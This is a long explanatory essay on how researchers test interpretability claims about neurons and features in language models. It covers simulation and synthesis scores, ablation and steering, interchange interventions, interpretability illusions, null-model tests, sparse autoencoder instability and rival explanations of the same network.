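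A correlation ignores errors of scale. If the real values are 10, 20 and 30, guesses of 1, 2 and 3 get a perfect score. It also doesn't reveal whether the errors matter to the model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measure this through the model's *loss*, which is its average error in predicting the next token. Ablating a neuron raises the loss, and the researchers calculate how much of the damage the simulated values undo:

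recovery = damage undone by the simulated values / most damage that could be undone

They report 73 percent recovery for strong activations. This is a percentage of the most damage that could be undone, which may be less than the total damage. If only 80 percent of the damage could be undone, for example, 73 percent recovery would undo about 58 percent of the total.

This version of simulation supports the content claim. It also partly supports the role claim, because it gives most weight to the activations that affect the model's predictions. However, it doesn't show what the neuron contributes to those predictions, so a label could perfectly describe when the neuron is active but leave out what it adds to the output.

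### Writing new text to activate it

In a *synthesis* test, a writer uses the label to compose passages that should activate the feature. These passages can cover cases that are rare in existing collections, such as a Swahili poem about chess. Tigges and colleagues found that text written from their descriptions could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

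Such a result supports the content claim, but the test measures only precision, because a writer of chess passages would never discover that the neuron also responds to sports tournaments. A passage may also activate the neuron for a reason unrelated to the label, such as the formal style of a match report. To check for this, the writer can produce two versions that differ only in whether the game is chess or poker. A writer who can see the neuron's values while revising may also find a strong trigger by trial and error, even if the label is poor.

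### Ablating and steering

Ablation provides evidence about a feature's role in the model. If removing a feature changes the model's predictions, the model was using it. The feature's label is supported if the loss rises mainly on the inputs the label describes. For example, if ablating a neuron labeled "chess" raised the loss by 0.20 on chess passages and by 0.01 on other text, this would support the claim that the neuron helps the model with chess. If the loss rose by 0.20 on chess and 0.19 on everything else, the neuron would matter just as much for chess, but "chess" would be a poor description of its role. If the loss didn't rise at all, the label could still correctly describe what the neuron represents, or another component could be compensating for the neuron's removal.

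Steering tests whether a direction *can* produce a behaviour, which is weaker than showing that it normally does. The *Neuron Persona Library* illustrates the difference. It pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model who it was each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up, the model replied that it was a smallpox virus.

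This result is weak evidence for labelling the neuron "smallpox", let alone for concluding that the model has a smallpox persona, because the push was very large. The researchers started by adding a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical activation at that layer, and reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. The neuron might never have such an effect in ordinary use. They also used only one prompt, and a language model categorised the replies without any human checks. When the researchers reran 580 clear personas in three different batch layouts, only 536 reproduced.

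Moderate steering provides better evidence, especially if the researcher predicts the effect beforehand. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons selected by what activates them and what they add to the output steered models about as well as methods that require training. This supports the labels as descriptions of what the neurons can do. It doesn't show that the model uses the neurons that way without steering, so steering and ablation work best together.

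### Swapping internal states between two inputs

Patching can test a more specific claim about how a model reaches an answer. In an *interchange intervention*, a method that Geiger and colleagues developed, a researcher writes down a simple hypothesis H about the steps that the model M follows. One of these steps calculates a variable Z, and the researcher proposes that a particular part of the activation, z, carries it. The researcher then takes two inputs, a base b and a source s, runs the model on the source, and copies z from there into a run on the base. The same swap in H gives the output that the hypothesis predicts. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the two outputs match:

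IIA = (1/n) × Σᵢ [M(bᵢ with z from sᵢ) = H(bᵢ with Z from sᵢ)]

Here n is the number of pairs, and each square bracket counts as 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 if they aren't.

For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it stores the subtotal of the first two in z and then adds the third. The two inputs are (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). With the first as the base and the second as the source, the swap replaces the base's subtotal with 9, so the hypothesis predicts 9 + 3 = 12. If z carried only the first number, the network would instead output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. With the roles reversed, the source's subtotal is 3, and the hypothesis predicts 3 + 6 = 9. If the network outputs 12 and 9, the IIA is 1. If it outputs 12 and 10, the IIA is 0.5. The network's outputs without the swap, 6 and 15, would not distinguish the two accounts of z, because both predict them.

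The choice of pairs matters here too. The inputs (1, 4, 2) and (2, 3, 7) have the same subtotal, so the hypothesis predicts that a swap will change nothing, and the network would pass the test even if z had no effect on its output. If a task has only two possible answers, a wrong hypothesis may often predict the right answer, so an IIA of 0.6 could be close to chance.

A high IIA on well-chosen pairs is good evidence for the content and role claims together, because the swapped state has the predicted effect on the output. It can't establish the label claim if the label means more than the variable in H does. Suppose a researcher calls Z "intends to deceive", but H uses it only to choose between a true answer and a false one. Renaming it "gives the wrong answer" wouldn't change any prediction, so the score would stay the same. The structure claim also remains open, since a high score can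 be trivial if the researcher may search through sufficiently complicated ways of locating z.

### Interpretability illusions

Several studies from 2021 to 2023 described convincing results that turned out to be misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at which sentences most activated individual neurons in the language model BERT, using four collections of text that included Wikipedia and a set of books. A neuron's top sentences from one collection often shared an obvious pattern, but its top sentences from another collection shared a different one. Directions that combined several neurons had the same problem.

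Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the text collections, each of which covers only a narrow range of English. A label based on one collection could therefore be what Sen calls an objective illusion, and checking it on more sentences from the same collection would not reveal the mistake.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues found a similar problem with image classifiers in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023). The methods they studied explain a classifier by running it on a second set of images in which people have marked concepts such as "bed" or "grass". When they changed this second set, the explanations of the same classifier changed greatly. The concepts were also often harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. This makes it less likely that the classifier was using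 them.

Interventions can also mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). A tiny network illustrates the problem. For an input x, its three neurons have the values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which is always x. Only h₃ matters in practice, because h₁ does not affect the output and h₂ never changes.

Suppose a researcher proposes that the network stores x along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. To test this, the researcher patches that direction from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). Copying only the part along the chosen direction adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the researcher predicted. But the direction doesn't include h₃, the only neuron that carries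 x to the output in ordinary use. The patch worked by setting h₂ to 2, a value it never otherwise takes.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same effect in real language models when the models recalled facts and when they worked out which person's name should complete a sentence. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even reasonable explanations could meet it. They attributed the cases in real models to the way the directions had been trained and evaluated. The toy example is still a good reason to compare patched values with those that occur on ordinary inputs, because this check would immediately reveal the problem with h₂.

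Later methods for writing labels are meant to avoid reading only the top examples. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues gave guidelines for writing labels that hold across a wider range of activating texts. They also introduced a score based on the effects of intervening on a feature, which picked up features that the input-based scores had missed. Neither change solves the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues raised, because a researcher still has to choose which texts to use.

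### The dispute over neurons

These problems matter for the dispute over whether neurons are already easy to interpret. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, which also reinterpreted the cat and car neuron, counts a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative values separately, as two *poles*. For the language model Qwen3-32B, it roughly estimates that 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related functions, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

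Earlier results were far worse. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons in a small model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. But the models, tools and scoring rules have all changed since then, so these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the neurons themselves.

Using neurons makes the structure claim easier to defend. A neuron is part of the model's architecture, whereas a sparse autoencoder's direction may be a product of the autoencoder. Researchers had long accepted that risk because they thought descriptions based on neurons would be much less compact. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and they used the neurons to trace circuits. This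 makes neurons a serious alternative, though it doesn't show that each neuron has a meaning of its own.

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues tested this in November on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which most neurons belong to groups called experts and a router selects a few experts for each token. The researchers traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one far more important than the rest. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers used for the simulation and synthesis tests above. They also ran a detection test, in which a judge used a description to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was 95 percent accurate against random text.

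A hypothetical chess label for a neuron could score about 98 percent against random text with a recall of only 30 percent. A score that high rules out descriptions that are completely wrong, but it doesn't show that a description covers most of what activates the neuron, or that it can distinguish chess passages that activate the neuron from those that don't.

Tigges and colleagues have a good answer to the first worry. Their results suggest that weak activations hardly matter. When they ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model, the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their values are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If the chess neuron affected the model only when it was strongly active, its weak response to sports tournaments would make little difference, and "chess"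 might describe it adequately. But this can't explain why the neuron is inactive on 80 of the 200 chess passages, which is the second worry.

An average rise of 2.9 percent in the loss is small. If the loss were 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token would fall from about 13.5 to 12.8 percent. But the errors could still be large in a few places. If the whole increase fell on one token in every hundred, the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330 in those places. Where the increase occurred would matter a great deal to someone looking for rare, dangerous behaviour.

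### How far the sparsity result extends

If a model needs more of its weaker activations, descriptions of the strongest ones leave more of its computation unexplained. The 23-model study by inneratom-ai is relevant to the dispute for this reason, though it tested no labels. With the same 2.9 percent limit on the rise in loss, the largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5 percent of its neurons for each token, while Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8 percent of expert neurons.

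Part of this difference comes from what the two studies counted. Goodfire's model also has a shared expert that is active for every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12 percent. So the model is still sparse, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

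All four families of dense models, which have no router, followed the same pattern as Gemma 3. The number of neurons needed rose by a factor of 1.4 to 20.5 from the smallest model to the largest, reaching about 286,000 per token in the largest Gemma 3 model. Both sides can cite these results, since larger models use a smaller fraction of their neurons but a greater number of them, which gives researchers more to describe.

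The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly chess passages to one expert, that expert's neurons will rarely receive anything else, and the label "chess" will seem to describe them well. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai used a standard clustering method to group the same tokens without the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The researchers have not run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may differ there.

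### Which texts and which neurons

The choice of test texts brings back the problem of the BERT illusion. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post that praises Goodfire's work, the author argues that interpretability is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on several unusual kinds of text:

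- puzzles with randomly generated rules that the model has to learn from the prompt
- random words strung together
- rare tokens and phrases known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and similar documents that training has given special emphasis
- prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

A description might do well on Wikipedia and fail on all of these. The author also proposes a simple baseline test of whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The chess label might fail even this test, since anyone can see that a prompt is about chess without looking at a neuron.

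The dispute also concerns only the neurons inside the layers, while many probes and steering vectors use the activations that pass between layers. Linsefors expects overlapping features only between layers, and points out that a method for dividing a model's weights into working parts found fewer active parts than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, a "deception" direction found between layers could still overlap with other features and need to be separated from them, even if every neuron had a single function.

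### Potts, Hilton and the larger question

Some critics accept that Cammarata may be right about many neurons but doubt that it changes much. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of leading models' inner workings, said that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. All three responded to the essay about three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements.

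In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), Potts defends the field against the complaint that networks are too complex to understand, replying that biologists face a harder task and seem "undaunted". But Potts also wanted methods with a clear path from analysis to better models, and could not yet point to a success in safety. In an earlier study with Huang and Geiger, Potts had found high error rates in the 2023 neuron labels. The labels also did badly when the researchers intervened to test whether the neurons played the roles the labels described.

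The new measurements show that the thesis is more than a hunch, at least for one model. They do much less to answer Hilton, because 90 percent of neuron poles could each have one main function while researchers understood very little of how hundreds of thousands of neurons produce an answer together. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

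### What counts as one concept

The figure of 90 percent also depends on how people count jobs. Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron whose weaker activations include stories about other voyages and steam engines from the same period. A strict judge could count three jobs here, while a more generous one could count a single job with offshoots. Cammarata notes that the percentage also changes with the cutoff for weak activations and with choices such as whether to count related idioms in two languages as one thing.

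For example, suppose 100 poles match Cammarata's estimate, so that 90 have one main job, seven have two related jobs, and three are not understood. Suppose also that half of the 90 have offshoots. Two people could agree about what activates every neuron and still report different figures. Someone who counts every offshoot as a separate job would report that 45 percent of poles have one job, while someone who counts two related jobs as one broad job would report 97 percent.

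The count also depends on whether researchers look at a neuron's inputs or its output. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe has two jobs based on its inputs, a password-cracking program and a Gospel, but only one based on its output. An automatically written description of its inputs did not mention "John". A neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of one fixed vector to the activation, so judging by output tends to give fewer jobs. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This result doesn't confirm the 90 percent estimate, because it measures something different.

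Tigges and colleagues partly avoid the problem by grouping a neuron's activations by the connections involved and treating the similarity of the texts as secondary. But someone still has to decide when two groups differ enough to count separately. One of their examples is a Colorado neuron with a rare "tornado" mode. The topics are unrelated, but both words end in "ado", so a person thinking about spelling might count them as one pattern.

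Measuring how well a description predicts the neuron's activity avoids some of this arbitrariness. One way, suggested by Dennett's account of real patterns, is to count the bits needed to record which passages activate the neuron, given the description. In the chess example, suppose the collection contains 300 passages about other board games and 1,200 about sports tournaments, besides the 200 about chess. The table compares three descriptions.

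| Description | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2,423 |
| "Chess" | 30 | 60 | 2,028 |
| "Games and tournaments" | 85 | 20 | 1,740 |
| "Often chess, sometimes other board games, occasionally sports tournaments" | 85 | 20 | 1,546 |

"Chess" has the best precision and would do best in a test that used only the strongest activations. The broader label saves more bits because it covers most of the passages that activate the neuron. The last description saves another 194 bits because it also gives a rough idea of how likely each topic is to activate the neuron. That saving is probably larger than the number of bits needed to encode its extra words, so the calculation favours the last description on this collection. It doesn't show whether that description covers one function or three.

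Cammarata considers the overall percentage unimportant and included it partly because early readers wanted a rough number. Cammarata cares more about why different things share a neuron. The next evidence may come from inneratom-ai, which plans a labelling study to test the 90 percent claim. The result will be hard to interpret unless the researchers decide beforehand what counts as one job, how weak an activation they will include and which texts they will use.

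## When rival explanations fit equally well

Even if researchers agree beforehand on what counts as one job, a description that predicts a neuron's activity well can mislead in two ways. The same method might have produced an equally convincing description of a network that had learned nothing, or several contradictory descriptions might fit the evidence equally well. Researchers can check for the first problem by running their method on a *null model*, a system they know lacks the structure in question. The second is harder to notice, because someone who has found one explanation that fits has little reason to look for another.

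### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the photographs, but these were statistical errors. If an analysis tests 10,000 places with a 5 percent chance of a false positive at each, it will flag about 500 even if none of them respond. Correcting for the number of tests solves this problem.

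*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with the language model BERT. The researchers gave BERT random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and searched its activations for patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found some, and a simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

The correlations would probably disappear after a correction like the one for the salmon, but a probe's success can be harder to dismiss. A random network still passes on some information about which words a sentence contains, and "dreadful" is good evidence of a bad review. It is therefore more informative to compare the probe with the same probe on randomised networks than with random guessing. The paper proposes the following test:

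p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of randomised networks)

If 7 of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, so the result could easily be an artefact. If none do, p is about 0.01.

The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was reliably better than 100 randomised versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were reliably better. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small model, Pythia-160M. For this probe, the researchers kept the model's trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised only the layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. With random layers, this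 fell to about 38 percent by the end of the model. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be chance. The claim that the model computes something about geography therefore passed the test, but much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

A layer can fail the test and still contain the information. The other layers of BERT contain information about parts of speech, but random layers preserve much of it too. What the test measures also depends on the null model. Keeping the embeddings tests what the layers add, while shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have succeeded by memorising its examples.

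The paper more broadly proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure errors. They would then report the size of the errors, how much the explanation changes with a different random seed or dataset, and which null models it beats. Once they have made those initial choices, which explanation is best no longer depends on anyone's opinion. This is a form of perspective-relative objectivity, and it has the same weakness, because researchers can choose the questions after seeing which ones favour their preferred explanation. The proposal only requires them to disclose the choice.

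### Readable features in untrained networks

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by how well labels predict when their features are active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores can tell a trained model from an untrained one. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

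- the ordinary trained model
- a version in which random noise, with the same mean and variance as the original weights, replaced every weight
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it stood before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation

The researchers trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens. Each had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, and used 32 of them at a time. The researchers picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder, and a language model wrote a label for each one. They tested the labels by *fuzzing*, in which the same model saw passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the label whether those tokens activate the feature. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this test and perfect judgement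 scores 1.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection tests gave similar results, and the usual measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations also did not clearly separate trained from random models. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models. The scores are therefore least informative for the larger models, where people are most likely to rely on them.

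One measure did show a difference. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where each p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on one token. A feature that is active only on "percent" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models it stayed low. But it was also high in the control, where the labels were useless, so high entropy is a good sign only if the label still predicts the feature.

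The untrained networks probably have readable features because language already comes divided into meaningful units. A given token always enters the network as the same vector, and random layers transform this vector without erasing it. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on "percent". The label "percent" correctly describes the feature's content, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model learned the concept. An earlier study found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way a particular word is.

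Heap and colleagues show that a high average label score is weak evidence that autoencoders find more in trained models than in randomly initialized ones. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models.

### Evidence that fits several explanations

An explanation is *identifiable* if enough evidence of the kind available would single it out. Collecting more of the same data reduces the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but it doesn't make an explanation identifiable. If someone knows only that two numbers add up to 10, measuring the sum a million times will not reveal whether they are 3 and 7 or 4 and 6. Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together in the activations, no method that only tries to reconstruct those activations can reliably separate them without further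 assumptions.

A better experiment can sometimes distinguish between rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network with one input, which is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher could include A, B, both or neither in a circuit, so there are four possible circuits. The table shows whether each makes the right prediction in three tests.

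| Circuit | Ablate everything else | Input 0, set A to 1 | Input 0, set B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| A only | right | right | wrong |
| B only | right | wrong | right |
| A and B | right | right | right |

The usual ablation test leaves three candidates: A, B and the full circuit, which is the correct one. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the full circuit and leaves A and B tied. Since A and B play the same role in the network, no general preference for simplicity could separate them. Researchers can identify the full circuit only by setting the components directly. But in a large network, they don't know which interventions will separate the candidates, and they often don't say which alternatives they have left open. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) gives the example of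 a well-known study that patched ten components of GPT-2 Small without stating whether those components accounted for every causal pathway.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows how many rival explanations even a small network can have. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

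They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places that matched each algorithm's steps. They found 159 matches across the two algorithms. All of them scored perfectly on interchange interventions, the swap tests described earlier, so these tests did not rule out either algorithm.

For example, in a second network of the same design, one neuron's value was above 0.321 when both inputs were 0, between −0.003 and 0.321 when exactly one was 1, and below −0.003 when both were 1. If a researcher puts the boundary between "on" and "off" at −0.003, the neuron detects that the inputs are not both 1; at 0.321, it detects that neither input is 1. The two readings disagree whenever exactly one input is 1. Either can be part of a correct account of the circuit, as long as the researcher also changes the readings of the other neuron in that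 layer and of the next layer to match.

Some of this ambiguity comes from allowing only logic gates. A researcher who allowed three values could report that the neuron counts how many inputs are 1, instead of having to choose between the two readings. Many of the 45,543 circuits may also differ by only a connection or two, so the count probably overstates how many distinct explanations there are. But it would be hard to explain away all the rivals this way, because the 85 circuits and the two algorithms don't depend on where anyone put the boundary for a neuron.

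The number of rival explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some reason to hope that large models, which must do many things, are less ambiguous than their size suggests, but nobody can check by listing every circuit in them. The researchers also trained a network larger than the logic-gate ones to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

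### When the map can be arbitrarily complex

To run a swap test, a researcher has to specify where an activation encodes each variable of the proposed algorithm. An *alignment map* does this by translating the activation into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variables. The researcher swaps the numbers that stand for the variables between two inputs, then translates the result back into an activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to almost any network that performs it.

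The proof assumes that someone could in principle list all the inputs, as is true of texts and digital images, and that different inputs always produce different activations. It also assumes that, for every possible answer, each layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network has room for all the algorithm's steps.

1. Because no two inputs share an activation, an activation identifies its input. Anyone who knows the input can calculate any variable in any algorithm for the task.
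2. The map can be chosen so that every number in the new list identifies the input by itself, like a serial number. The researcher can then let one of these numbers stand for the variable Z, whatever Z is.
3. Swapping that number between two inputs usually produces a list whose serial numbers disagree. No ordinary input produces such a list, so nothing yet determines which activation it should translate back into.
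4. The map can therefore translate it into an unused activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. There are enough of these for every such list to have its own.
5. Repeating this at each layer makes the network pass every swap test.

In the earlier example, a network adds three numbers. If the proposed algorithm predicts that a swap will give 12, the map supplies an activation that produces 12, whether or not the network ever calculates a subtotal. The algorithm is in the map, much as the knowledge of German verbs was in Goedecke's imagined mind-reader.

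A map like this might amount to a huge lookup table that no one could learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, then has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a flexible map, this algorithm scored 100 percent on swap tests in randomly initialised Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

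The maps worked on new sentences but failed on names that had not appeared in training. Ordinary held-out examples are therefore not enough, and testing on new names is a useful safeguard.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by restricting the map, and each restriction assumes something about how the model stores information.

| Map | Where a variable can be | Assumption about the model |
|---|---|---|
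| Identity | in its own group of neurons | neurons are the natural units |
| Linear | along its own set of directions | directions are the natural units |
| Non-linear | anywhere | almost none |

If the test wrongly assumes that features are encoded linearly, it can miss something real. In Shi and colleagues' example, a single number h is positive for texts about dogs and negative for texts in French. A linear map can only rescale h or reverse its sign, so every swap changes both features together, and the researcher might conclude that the network has no separate variable for French. A non-linear map could find that variable by treating positive and negative values differently. But a map flexible enough to do this in general may also find things that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to balance a map's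 accuracy against its complexity.

They do report some evidence in favour of linear maps. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, so its score could not be used to tell when the model learned the task. The linear map's score rose roughly as the model improved. However, it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can perform part of the task itself.

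Researchers can also use a null model here, by training the same kind of map on randomised copies of the network and counting only the improvement over those copies as evidence. By this standard, the 100 percent score is not evidence. The comparison can't show that the linear assumption is true, but it can show when a result depends mostly on the map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats passing tests based on such maps as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation. Even that overstates the tests' value when the map is unrestricted, because almost every algorithm passes them.

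### Different dictionaries from the same data

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require a proposed algorithm to start from, but its results depend on other choices. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were each within about 45 degrees of the corresponding vector of its partner.

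In Pythia-160M, the two dictionaries had about 33,000 features each and shared 42 percent of them. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, they shared only 30 percent. The unshared features were often easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a detection test, but its partner in the other dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

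Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that the autoencoders are at least partly dividing the same space in different ways. They found that larger dictionaries overlapped less, and that even with nine dictionaries, about 35 percent of features appeared in only one. If the autoencoders differed only because the model has far more features than a dictionary can hold, and each found a different sample of real ones, larger dictionaries should overlap more, because each would cover more of the total.

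Changing the size of the dictionary causes similar problems. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller dictionaries leave out information that larger ones capture. But the features in larger dictionaries often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so they aren't basic units. The paper suggests choosing whatever size suits the task.

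Some methods are more stable than others. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older type of autoencoder, and earlier studies using it with smaller dictionaries reported that over 90 percent of features were shared. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports a consistency of 0.80 for language models with suitable design choices. This figure is an average similarity, so it doesn't mean that 80 percent of features were shared. If 70 percent of feature pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest had 0.4, the average would be about 0.80.

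*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) points out that when a feature fails to reappear, the second autoencoder may still have found the same region of activation space and described it with different directions. The two earlier systems that described a horse, mouse, truck and spoon with axes 45 degrees apart are a small example. Two autoencoders that differed in this way would share no features by Paulo and Belrose's rule, or only just share them, but both would recover the same plane containing the four objects. A researcher whose "deception" direction changes with the seed might therefore still have a reproducible finding about the region around it.

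### Quine's two manuals

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that translation has a similar problem. In his example, a linguist is learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "gavagai" could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but would first have to work out which word in the language means "same". A rival linguist can translate that word as "belongs to the same animal as", and every answer will fit both translations.

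Quine argued that two complete translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say in any situation and still disagree with each other. He thought that no fact makes one of them correct, not merely that the correct one is hard to find.

A researcher can do the same with the XOR network, changing the reading of one neuron from "not both" to "neither" as long as other neurons' readings change to compensate. A flexible alignment map allows even more freedom, because it can make whatever adjustment a proposed algorithm needs. In both cases, researchers are testing a whole set of interpretations together, so the evidence doesn't force them to reject any particular label.

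Quine's linguist can only watch and question speakers, whereas interpretability researchers can read every number in a network, set any of them to any value, run the same input again, and train a new copy from the start. In the network with components A and B, three circuits fit the ordinary behaviour, but only one also fits the results of setting each component directly. Many disagreements that look like Quine's may therefore remain only because nobody has yet run the right experiment.

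This advantage has limits. Quine thought that even complete physical knowledge of a language's speakers would not settle which translation is correct. Researchers have a network's weights, which is close to complete physical knowledge of it, yet they still disagree about what to call its parts. They can set a neuron to 0.2 and see what happens, but that result alone doesn't settle whether 0.2 counts as "on".

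### When a disagreement matters

If two explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention on every possible input, the choice between them may be a matter of convenience. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world with different quantities but make the same predictions. Engineers use whichever makes the calculation easier.

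In practice, researchers only know that two explanations give the same predictions for the inputs and interventions they have tried. Their predictions can still differ in cases that come up later. For example, "deception" and "mistrust between speakers" might predict the same activations of a feature throughout a collection of crime fiction, but they make opposite predictions about a friendly, successful scam in which the victim suspects nothing. Someone who wants to use the feature as an alarm should test that case first.

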